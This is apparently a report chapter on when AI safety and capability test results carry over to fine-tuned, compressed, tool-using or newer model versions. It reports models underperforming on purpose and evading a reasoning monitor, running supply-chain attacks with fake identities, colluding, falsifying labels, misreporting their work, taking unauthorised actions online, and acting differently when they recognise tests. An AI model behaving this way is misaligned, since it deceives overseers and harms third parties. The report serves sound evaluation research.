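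The old test may also miss the area where the new training matters most. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a model that researchers fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions to assess credit risk. Its refusal rate on general safety benchmarks fell by only 4 points, but it refused none of the hostile prompts about fair lending, and 96% of its replies to them justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion. A nearly unchanged general score therefore can't replace a test in the system's own field, though a single case presented to demonstrate repair software doesn't show how common such problems are.

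### Checkpoints and new versions

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Comparing checkpoints shows when the model's behaviour starts to change, which may be after it has finished learning the task.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout a 40-step training run and compared them with checkpoints trained on secure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 and showed no significant misalignment, but its misalignment increased sharply after that. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier checkpoint had at least 90% of the task skill without significant misalignment. When the training data was medical advice, no checkpoint met both conditions, because the misalignment appeared much earlier.

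Each test used 720 sentence completions, so it could miss a small or rare effect, and a result of "no significant effect" doesn't establish safety. But the pattern fits what Zhang and colleagues found in other models, where misalignment grew in most experiments as the model fitted its training data more closely.

Other studies disagree about the effect of extra training during ordinary fine-tuning. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, unsafe compliance either rose with each pass through the data or stayed elevated. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, harmful replies generally increased during the first two passes and then decreased. An assessor who tested a copy from the second pass could therefore overestimate or underestimate the final copy's risk, even if both copies had the same task scores.

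Separate versions of a commercial model can differ even more. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) put models in a long business simulation and counted emails that contained false claims, manipulation or proposals to collude. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models. Within a company's family of models, versions typically differed from the family average by about 10 percentage points, while the family averages differed by only about 2. This exaggerates the contrast, because averages vary less than the individual results behind them and the totals for some models were small. Even so, knowing which company made a model was little help in predicting how a new version would behave.

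### Compression

Developers often test a full-precision model and then ship a compressed copy that fits on a phone or laptop. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of 16 values, which makes the model about a quarter of its original size. People usually check that the copy is still capable, but assume without testing that it still refuses the requests the original refused.

Kaya tested 4-bit copies of the same three models with a stress test of their refusals and a set of 400 jailbreak prompts.

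| Model | Harmful replies in the stress test | Jailbreak prompts fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only the 6.2-point increase and the 10.3-point fall were statistically significant. Kaya also read a sample of Qwen2.5-3B's replies without knowing which version had written them, and estimated a larger increase of 19.4 points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33. Llama-3.2-3B improved, but it also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks.

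The effect of rounding on refusals depends on the exact errors in a particular copy, not only on their size. Kaya tested whether refusals are so fragile that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, by adding errors as large as the rounding errors but in a random pattern. These moved the results in both directions, with an average change close to zero. Reversing the real rounding errors reversed the effect, and scaling them changed it roughly in proportion. Another common 4-bit format did not significantly change the results of either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B.

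Loss of general ability did not predict changes in safety results either. The copy of Qwen2.5-3B whose predictions of harmless text worsened most showed no significant change in the stress test. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), based on 48,603 replies to safety tests, makes the same point in its title. According to Kaya's summary, refusal rates in that audit changed by up to 57 points for some compressed copies, but by no more than 3 for any copy in one widely used 4-bit format.

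Compression can also affect a model whose weights stay the same. While a model writes, it keeps a working memory of the conversation so far, called the key-value cache, which the operator can compress by storing it less precisely. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured how many of 320 harmful requests various models refused as the cache shrank.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
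|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 36.2% | 38.4% | 35.9% | 6.6% |

Quantizing the models to 8 or 4 bits changed their refusal rates by no more than 2.2 percentage points, but at 2 bits the rates collapsed. At 3 bits, the results differed so much between models that nobody could have predicted one model's result from another's.

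A system's refusal rate can stay nearly the same while many of its individual replies change. At 3 bits, Mixtral's refusal rate fell by only 1.6 points, but it answered 40 of the 120 requests it had previously refused and refused about 35 it had previously answered. At 8 bits, it answered only 12 of the requests it had previously refused, so the 40 are probably more than the ordinary variation that Kaya measured. If the 40 newly answered requests are more dangerous than the 35 or so newly refused ones, the system has become less safe even though its refusal rate barely changed.

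For the hypothetical assistant, a promise not to change the weights is therefore too narrow, because the provider could keep that promise and still compress the cache.

### Settings, tools and longer tasks

Changes around the model can affect capability more than a new version of the model does, as happened with the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. Their effect on refusals and other safeguards is harder to predict. Fraser and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 increased the average rate of unsafe compliance for their Llama models but made no clear difference for their Mistral models.

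A limit on the length of replies can hide harm. Kaya stopped replies after 128 tokens, and 85% of those from the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B reached the limit. Many started like a refusal, began to comply and were then cut off. The automated judge found harm in 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's stress-test replies, but Kaya's own labels implied a rate of 38%. On a smaller set of prompts, tripling the limit raised the estimated effect of compression from 4 to 6 points. The March tests of the assistant stopped at 2,000 tokens, but a three-hour task could produce far more text.

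A model with a browser might agree to a harmless task and then cause harm while doing it, which a refusal rate measured in chat can't capture. In *Safety by Measurement*, Grey and Segerie (2025) recommend testing a model with different sets of tools and resources, from almost none to everything that might be relevant.

Few ready-made tests measure how adding a tool such as a browser changes an AI assistant's safety. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 covered only known risks, usually with fixed prompts. The benchmarks had hardly explored weaknesses in tool use or failures over several steps. Someone assessing an assistant with a new browser therefore can't look up a typical effect and has to measure it.

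Longer tasks raise failure rates partly because they give a model more opportunities to fail, even if it behaves no worse at each step. In the business simulation, the best-behaved model produced misaligned emails 3.5% of the time, yet every model produced at least one in half or more of its runs. If each email independently has a 3.5% chance of being misaligned, and a run has 20 emails (an invented figure), the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.035)²⁰, or 51%. Real errors may not be independent, because a model that starts to deceive may continue, or may notice a mistake and correct it. Either way, the March tests' upper bound of 1% per conversation does not apply to a three-hour task.

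### Models that work together

Companies increasingly combine several models, for example by having one plan a task, another carry it out and a third check the result. Testing each model separately doesn't establish whether the combination is safe. A capable model may refuse a dangerous task, while a weaker one may agree to it but lack the skill. Each could pass its own test, but together they might complete the task if the capable model helped with parts that look harmless.

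The models also receive different inputs. Testers usually play a user, but in a combined system many messages come from other models. Some failures require more than one participant. In the business simulation, several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, misbehaved mostly by openly proposing collusion, and a model tested alone has nobody to collude with.

The rates reported from that simulation can't show how much the combination added, because there are no matching figures for the same models working alone. Yu and colleagues cite tests in which groups of AI agents copied one another's decisions or amplified one another's biases. Those tests show that new failures can appear, but provide little evidence of how often they will appear in a different combination.

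### When a model recognises a test

All of these comparisons assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption only if it changes what the model does.

Evidence that a model recognised its situation doesn't show that it changed its behaviour. A model may remark that a task looks artificial and then carry on as it would have otherwise. Similarly, in Anthropic's July 2026 incidents, two models recognised that their targets were real, but only one stopped.

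Assessors need to measure both how often a model recognises tests and how recognition affects its behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and in 2% when it does. If it recognises one test in five, the assessor will see misbehaviour in 8.4% of runs. If the next version recognises three in five, the assessor will see 5.2%. The rate in real use is still 10%, even though the measured rate has fallen by more than a third. If recognition didn't affect behaviour, the increase in recognition wouldn't have changed the measured rate.

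The increase in evaluation awareness that OpenAI reported between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra is evidence about whether the models recognise tests, not about whether recognition affects their behaviour. To measure that effect, testers would have to give both versions the same tasks with and without clues that suggest a test, and compare the results. Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't is less reliable, because the tasks that look most artificial may also be the easiest to handle safely, and because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

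Grey and Segerie report that researchers have made language models do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while still scoring normally on other tests. This shows that models can underperform selectively, but not that they do so without being made to.

More testing may not solve the problem. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that detects an unsafe model 90% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. A clean result is then nine times as likely from a safe model, and three independent clean results favour safety by a factor of 729. But suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unsafe model has an even chance of recognising the whole series of tests and behaving like a safe one throughout. Then no number of clean results can favour safety by more than a factor of two. More generally, Kaur argues that if one decision by the model governs its behaviour in every test,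 repeating the tests can't add more information than that decision allows.

### The evidence for each kind of change

The ratings in the last column refer to what we can infer about other systems from these experiments. Even strong evidence that a change can have an effect may be weak evidence about the size of that effect in a particular product.

| Change | Effect on capability | Effect on propensity or safeguards | Strength of evidence |
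|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on narrow, harmful data | Small in most models, a loss of about 6 points in two of eight | From almost none to a large increase in bad behaviour on other subjects | Strong that it can happen, weak for predicting how much |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | Usually better at the new task, sometimes unable to answer other questions properly | More unsafe compliance in some models, little change or improvement in others | Moderate; results vary with data, random seed and judge |
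| More training steps | Most of the task skill may come early | Misalignment may increase after that | Moderate; the timing depends on the training data |
| Compressing weights to 8 bits | Almost none | Individual replies change, rates do not | Moderate; three small models |
| Compressing weights to 4 bits | Usually a small loss | More refusals, fewer or no change, depending on the exact copy | Good that copies differ; limited to small models |
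| Compressing the cache | Not compared here | Little change in refusal rates at 8 or 4 bits, collapse at 2 bits | Moderate; 320 requests per model |
| Harness and reasoning effort | Very large on some tasks | Little direct evidence | Strong for capability on one benchmark |
| Temperature | Not compared here | More unsafe compliance in one kind of model, no clear effect in another | Weak to moderate; two kinds of small model |
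| Tools and longer tasks | More actions and more attempts | New kinds of failure and more chances to fail | Weak on the size of the effect; few benchmarks test it |
| Several models together | May exceed what any one of them will do alone | Collusion and other failures that need a partner | Weak; no matching tests of the models alone |
| Greater recognition of tests | Measured ability may be too low if the model holds back | Measured behaviour may look better than behaviour in use | Moderate for recognition, weak for its effect on behaviour |

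## Testing the most capable version to cover the weaker ones

In one row of its table, the assistant suggested that testing three-hour tasks might provide a bound for shorter ones. Developers apply the same reasoning to whole models. They test the most capable version they can produce, often with its safeguards removed, and if that version isn't dangerous, they conclude weaker versions aren't either.

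This is a bounding argument. It usually appears in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, discuss safety cases built on inability, where the central claim is that a model can't do some harmful thing. A bounding argument extends such a claim to other versions. It has four premises:

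1. Testers brought the tested version close to its best performance.
2. Every variant that the argument covers is no more capable than the tested version.
3. No later tool or method will lift a covered variant above the tested version.
4. The tested version scored below the danger threshold by a stated margin.

The conclusion is that every covered variant is also below the threshold. If the first three premises were exactly true, any score below the threshold would be enough. The margin is needed because those premises are usually only roughly true.

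OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains an argument of this kind. OpenAI wanted to know whether Astra could help an expert create a new biological threat, which would put the model at the company's Critical level for biology. It gave three tests of biological prediction to Astra and to a helpful-only copy, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

| Test | Threshold | Astra | Helpful-only copy |
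|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of mutations on a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

On a fourth test, Astra scored 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat Astra as Critical in biology. In the same document, OpenAI warns that all these results are a lower bound on the model's ability, so the conclusion depends on whether the gaps between the scores and the thresholds are wide enough to cover whatever the tests missed. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and based them on internal discussion and advice from outside experts.

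### How close the tests came to the model's best

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI also gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to produce a biological weapon, with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, below the threshold, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90.00%. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, leaves refused questions out of its own scores. That method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

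Time limits can hide an ability too. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted weaknesses. A model had to find a way to gain administrative control of the research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures.

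The testers' setup may also matter. The firm Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges against real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, but none of the hardest "Elite" ones, and didn't break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts let Astra use up to 64 subagents, helpers that work on parts of a task. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a test build of a widely used browser that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it broke into the official release. The targets were different, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the setup. Still, anyone relying on Irregular's result alone would have underestimated what Astra could do.

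A model might also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This shows that Astra can conceal an ability on request, but it isn't evidence that Astra does so unprompted. OpenAI accepts that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it did. A safety margin would have needed to be about 16 points to cover what Astra concealed in this test.

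In 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said that the institute's methods had a long way to go before anyone could claim they reached the "ceiling" of what a well-motivated actor could achieve. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI similarly regards its December results as the models' minimum capabilities.

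Tests can also overstate ability. A mistake in Zero Energy's router let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended. This makes the result weaker evidence of what the models can do, but in a bounding argument an overestimate only makes the conclusion more cautious.

### Whether the other versions are really weaker

The second premise is safest when the tested version differs from the others only in having a block removed. If a filter can only stop a model's output, the model can't do anything with the filter on that it couldn't do with it off. The premise is less certain for a helpful-only copy, because different training gives it different weights. In OpenAI's tests, the helpful-only copy did slightly better than Astra on two tasks and slightly worse on the third. The differences may be due to chance, but evaluators can't assume that the helpful-only copy will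 always score higher. For the protein test, where the copy did worse, OpenAI took the sensible precaution of using the better of the two scores.

A model that is more capable overall can also be weaker at some tasks. Astra is much better than Sol at attacking computers, and solved 86 of Irregular's challenges to Sol's 34. Yet Sol did better on two of SecureBio's biology tests, by 0.6 and 6 points, and on two design tests that OpenAI is now retiring. A developer who tested only Astra, because it was the newer and stronger model, would have underestimated Sol on those four tests.

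Many changes remove one ability and add another. Fine-tuning a model on medicine might improve its biology and weaken its programming. In the hypothetical case, the assistant with all three new features seems the most capable, but the old version may do better on a task that depends on an exact detail from 40 messages earlier. The new assistant's harness condenses older messages, whereas the old chat server sent the full conversation.

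A weaker copy can even be more dangerous because it is cheaper to run. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 10% of attempts, at $10 each, and a compressed copy succeeds in 4%, at $2 each. With $100, an attacker can make ten attempts with the original or 50 with the copy. If the attempts are independent, the chances of at least one success are:

original: 1 − 0.90¹⁰ = 65%

compressed copy: 1 − 0.96⁵⁰ = 87%

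The copy is less capable per attempt but more capable per dollar, so an assessor who calls one version weaker has to say whether they are comparing the two at the same number of attempts or on the same budget.

### Gains after the test

No test can establish the third premise, because it is about the future. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the classic estimate of later gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed five ways to improve a finished model: giving it tools, prompting it better, building software around it, choosing the best of several answers, and generating data for further training. To compare these, they converted each into a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Most of the gains were greater than a factor of five, and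 some were greater than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The review collected existing results and ran no experiments, and the models it covers are now very old. In 2026, AISI found that letting earlier models work longer on cyber tasks had rarely helped, because they failed to stay on task or couldn't recover from mistakes. Recent models make better use of the extra time. AISI's later study *More compute, more capability* showed that raising the limits on how long models work changes both their measured capability and how fast AI appears to be progressing. Success rates rose by up to 25 percent across seven benchmarks, and newer models benefited most, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. An allowance for later gains that was large enough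 for an old model may therefore be too small for a new one.

The size of the problem also depends on who controls the model. A company that hosts its own model can partly make the third premise true by refusing to let customers fine-tune the model and by limiting how long it runs. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can train the model further or connect it to new tools, and the developer can't undo that. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning. A model weakened in this way starts out less capable than the tested version but may not remain so.

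### How an improved harness uses up the margin

Suppose the assessor has the full assistant attempt 200 practice break-ins with its filter off. It succeeds in 60, or 30%, and the company's danger threshold is 50%. Suppose also that earlier versions of the model gained 20 percentage points on this test for every tenfold increase in training compute. The margin is then 20 points, equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. All of these numbers are invented.

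An improvement with a compute-equivalent gain of *g* adds this many points:

20 × log₁₀(*g*)

That comes to 14 points for a gain of five and 26 points for a gain of 20. The assessor also has to allow for chance. With 60 successes in 200 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 36%.

| Version | Starting from 30% | Starting from the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| As tested | 30% | 36% |
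| With a harness worth five times the compute | 44% | 50% |
| With a harness worth 20 times the compute | 56% | 62% |

Once the assessor allows for chance, a harness that gives a fivefold gain would leave no margin, even with the model's weights unchanged. Most of the improvements in Davidson and colleagues' review exceeded that gain. To allow for a twentyfold gain, the assessor would need an upper bound on the success rate of 24% or less, which means at most 37 successes in the 200 attempts.

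The conversion is rough, and two improvements may overlap or reinforce each other. If two harness changes were each worth a factor of five and their effects multiplied, they would raise the assistant by 28 points, from 30% to 58%.

Even specialists can misjudge how far a model is from a threshold. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168.

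### Why the argument does not cover behaviour

Testing the most capable version can put an upper bound on the capabilities of weaker ones, because a strong system can usually do what a weaker one can. This reasoning doesn't extend to propensity, because a more capable model may misbehave more or less than a weaker one, and which of them misbehaves more can differ from one test to the next.

For example, before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks and gave the model difficult security exercises in a simulation where earlier attempts had supposedly failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, getting malicious code into software that other people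 use. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such attacks in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5.

In this test the most capable model behaved worst. In three others it behaved better than Sol.

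| Test | Behaviour counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated exercises | Completed supply-chain attacks | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's difficult or impossible exercises | Attacks on a planted target that was off limits | About half | 0% |
| Apollo Research's simulated research task | Falsified data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks | Seriously misaligned actions | 0.135% | 0.063% |

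Completing an attack takes skill as well as inclination, so Sol's lower rate in AISI's test may partly reflect attacks that it started but couldn't finish. The rates also depend on small details such as the wording of the instructions, so no single rate describes Astra. In AISI results that OpenAI published at launch, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

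The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra's advantage over Sol is enormous in OpenAI's test with the planted target, but only a factor of two or three in realistic work. It takes this difference as a sign that OpenAI trained away particular failures and left the underlying problem alone. That is plausible, but the gap alone doesn't prove it, because the tests also differ in what they tempt a model to do. Either way, an assessor can't use a good score on one test of behaviour to bound the score on another.

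Safeguards don't reliably get stronger or weaker with capability either. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra, the more capable model, refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, while Sol refuses 59%. If OpenAI had tested only Astra and applied the result to Sol, it would have expected 8.5% of the requests to get through, but 41% did. AISI also found that safeguards varied widely across the industry, and its testers got past the protections of every system they tried (summarised in Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*).

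### What tests without safeguards establish

AISI tests models under permissive conditions, with some filters off and sometimes with open internet access, to learn what somebody could achieve by misusing them (AISI's *Incident Report*). The public gets a different configuration, and what we can infer about it from a test depends on what the testers removed and what they measured.

| Tested version | What follows for the public version | What does not follow |
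|---|---|---|
| Astra's helpful-only copy, below the Critical thresholds for biology | It is probably below them too, if the margins are wide enough | That it refuses dangerous requests |
| Astra in Zero Energy, without cyber safeguards | It probably has the same skills, and safeguards have to keep users from reaching them | That an ordinary user can reach them |
| Pre-release Astra in AISI's simulated exercises, without cyber classifiers | Its training alone may not keep it within its authorised scope | How often it would attack, in simulations or in real use |
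| Claude Mythos 5.1, if it is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 | Mythos's best performance is an upper bound for Fable's, given the same tools and running time | How well Fable's safeguards work |

The 29.2% might be an upper bound for the public Astra on the same exercises with the same instructions, since classifiers can only block things. Even then, the public version could exceed it, because a model that is blocked may try another route, and some of Astra's recorded misbehaviour consisted of working around obstacles. The figure is not a bound for other tasks or instructions. AISI also warns that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and may act differently when it believes they are real.

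The last row of the table applies only if its condition is met. People commonly describe Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards. If that is accurate, testing Mythos with every filter off gives about as good an upper bound on Fable's capabilities as an assessor could get, because the two differ only in their safeguards. But the assessor needs the provider to confirm that the weights, effort settings, tools and running time are the same. The bound also works in only one direction, so Fable passing a test with its safeguards on provides no evidence about what Mythos can do.

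A model still has the skills that its safeguards block, but readers often treat those skills as absent. For example, the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) describes the public Astra as having shipped without the part that earned its rating. OpenAI has in fact kept the model's advanced cyber skills behind refusals and other safeguards, and only a chosen group has access to them. A jailbreak could expose these skills to other users.

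Testing without safeguards is also risky. On 28 July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Mythos 5 took most of these actions and Sol took the rest. Neither model was on sale in the configuration AISI tested.

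### When nobody can show that a model is below the threshold

Developers have good reasons to use bounding arguments. One thorough test can cover thousands of variants that nobody could test separately. The conclusion doesn't depend on safeguards, so it still holds if a user finds a jailbreak or someone steals the weights. Developers can also err on the side of caution in some measurements, as OpenAI does when it counts refusals as correct answers.

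Critics reply that the argument needs an upper limit on capability, and tests establish only a lower one. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover a model's abilities after training it, and that its risks shift with each new harness or round of fine-tuning, so there is no fixed specification from which to calculate the upper limit. Each side is right about some models. If a model fails even the easy steps of an attack, the safety margin is wide enough to cover a lot of missed ability and later improvement. The margin is too small for models near the threshold, where the decision is hardest.

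The argument can also fail before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. In August 2026, before finishing its tests, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It increased its testing of safeguards and security controls, and by Astra's launch in September it had concluded that the model was at the Critical level.

From then on, the case for releasing Astra rested on its safeguards: refusals, filters, monitoring and restricted access. Evidence for these is harder to extend to untested variants. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate counts only the model's own refusals, and the other layers should stop many of the remaining requests. But attackers can retry, and if each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting past the refusals at least once. Monitoring has also become less certain,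 because OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does.

A later version can also fail on behaviour alone. OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not stay reliably within its authorised scope or report accurately on its own work. Capability tests of GPT-6 Astra could not have revealed these problems.

The hypothetical assessor may be in the same position. If the rented model is already above the company's threshold for break-ins, running the full assistant with its filter off can't show that the weaker versions are safe. The assessor instead has to test the filter in each version the company wants to release, starting with the browser, whose actions the filter doesn't check.

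## Calculating and checking what carries over

Before running new tests, the assessor will want to learn as much as possible from existing results. A short calculation can sometimes adjust an old failure rate for new circumstances. Each calculation assumes that something has stayed the same, and the assessor can check that assumption by predicting a test result, then running the test and comparing the two.

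### A changed mix of uses

The easiest case is a system that stays the same while people use it differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant fails in 0.1% of ordinary requests and 2% of long sessions with tools. If 95% of use is ordinary, the overall failure rate is:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%

If long sessions grow to 40% of use, the rate becomes:

0.60 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 2% = 0.86%

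The rate more than quadruples, although the assistant has become no worse at anything. Statisticians call this calculation reweighting.

The calculation is valid only if the failure rate within each class stays the same. A change to the system could alter those rates, and so could a different mix of tasks within a class. Suppose half of the old long sessions were shopping tasks, which failed 1% of the time, and half were programming tasks, which failed 3% of the time. If three-quarters of the new long sessions are programming tasks, the failure rate for long sessions rises from 2% to 2.5%. Narrower classes reduce this problem but leave fewer tests in each.

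Old tests also tend to contain few examples of a use that has only recently become common. If testers had drawn 300 sessions from the old mix, only about 15 would have been long. Even if none of the 15 had failed, the zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of 18% on the failure rate for long sessions. If long sessions make up 40% of use, they could add as much as 7 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

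The overall rate is harder to estimate when the new use includes a class that nobody has tested. Suppose 10% of the new use is sessions in which the assistant logs in to users' accounts, and the other 90% keeps the 60/40 split. The tested classes contribute 0.9 × 0.86%, or about 0.8%. The untested class could contribute between 0 and 10 percentage points, so the overall rate is between about 0.8% and 10.8%. Further tests of the other classes can't narrow that range much.

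### An upper bound for a new mix

An assessor who knows only the overall failure rate can still limit how much a new mix could raise it. Let *p(x)* be the share of old use that consists of input *x*, *q(x)* its share of new use, and *f(x)* the chance that the system fails on it. If no input is more than *w* times as common in the new use, and the system behaves the same way on each input, then:

new rate = Σ *q(x)f(x)* ≤ *w* × Σ *p(x)f(x)* = *w* × old rate

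In the example, long sessions become eight times as common and ordinary requests become less common. If the mix within each class is unchanged, *w* is 8, and the new rate is at most 8 × 0.195%, or 1.56%. The actual rate of 0.86% is lower because some of the old failures came from ordinary requests.

The bound is not very useful when there is little old evidence. After 300 clean trials, the assessor knows only that the old rate is probably below 1%, so the bound for the new mix is 8%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 2,400 clean trials.

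When the new use includes an input that had no chance of appearing in the old tests, *p(x)* is zero and no value of *w* is large enough. The assessor can apply the bound to the rest of the use, but then has to add the untested part's entire share of use to the result. None of the hypothetical assistant's March tests included a web page, so the calculation gives no useful limit for sessions with the browser.

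Attackers can also make *w* very large without any new feature. Suppose a jailbreak appears in one request in a million. If somebody posts it on a popular forum and it then appears in one request in a thousand, *w* is at least 1,000. An old failure rate of 0.1% would then allow a new rate of up to 100%.

### What has to stay the same

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a general theory of when an experimental result can move from one setting to another, which they call transportability. They noticed that researchers usually listed reasons a result might fail elsewhere but rarely stated the conditions under which it would hold. Researchers prefer to leave their assumptions unstated because stating them invites criticism.

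The method starts with a selection diagram. The analyst draws an arrow from each cause to its effect, then adds a marker pointing to anything that may work differently in the new setting. By leaving out a marker, the analyst claims that this part of the process is the same in both settings.

In a simple diagram from *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), the two populations differ in age. Suppose a treatment and a patient's age both affect recovery. The marker points to age and not to recovery, so the analyst is assuming that patients of the same age respond in the same way in both populations. The result then carries over through this formula:

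*P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)*

Here *x* is the treatment, *y* is recovery and *z* is age. The asterisk marks the new population, and *do(x)* means that an experimenter assigned the treatment instead of letting patients choose. The analyst takes the recovery rate at each age from the old experiment and weights it by the share of the new population at that age. The same calculation, with session types in place of ages, gave 0.86%.

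A second diagram from the same paper shows a case where reweighting would be a mistake. Researchers measured only a proxy for age. The two populations have the same age distribution, but the proxy relates to age differently in each. The proxy doesn't affect the outcome, so the old result applies without adjustment.

The same thing could happen with the assistant if long sessions fail more often only because attackers tend to have long sessions. Suppose an update stops the app from closing idle sessions, so everyone's sessions get longer but the users and their requests stay the same. The true failure rate is still 0.195%, but reweighting by length could give 0.86%. The assessor has to know why long sessions fail more often before deciding whether to reweight.

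For some diagrams, no formula can carry the result over. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company once gave a browser to randomly chosen users and measured how much more harm resulted. It has since replaced the model, which may directly affect harm, and now lets users switch on the browser themselves. Harm occurs in 4% of sessions for the half who switch it on and in 1% for the half who don't.

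Perhaps the browser causes the difference, in which case giving it to everyone would raise the overall rate to 4%. Or perhaps reckless users are the ones who switch it on, and they would cause as much harm without it, so the overall rate would stay at 2.5%. Both explanations fit the new data, and the old experiment can't show which is right because it used a different model. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, so the company would have to assign the browser at random again.

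*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a way to decide whany given causal diagram allows a result to be transferred. The answer is reliable only if the diagram is, and nobody can draw a reliable diagram of the causes inside a language model. The theory is therefore more useful when the users change than when the model does. After a change to the weights, the assessor usually has to assume that the process producing the outcome may have changed, and test the new version.

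### Comparing two checkpoints

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model had completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts.

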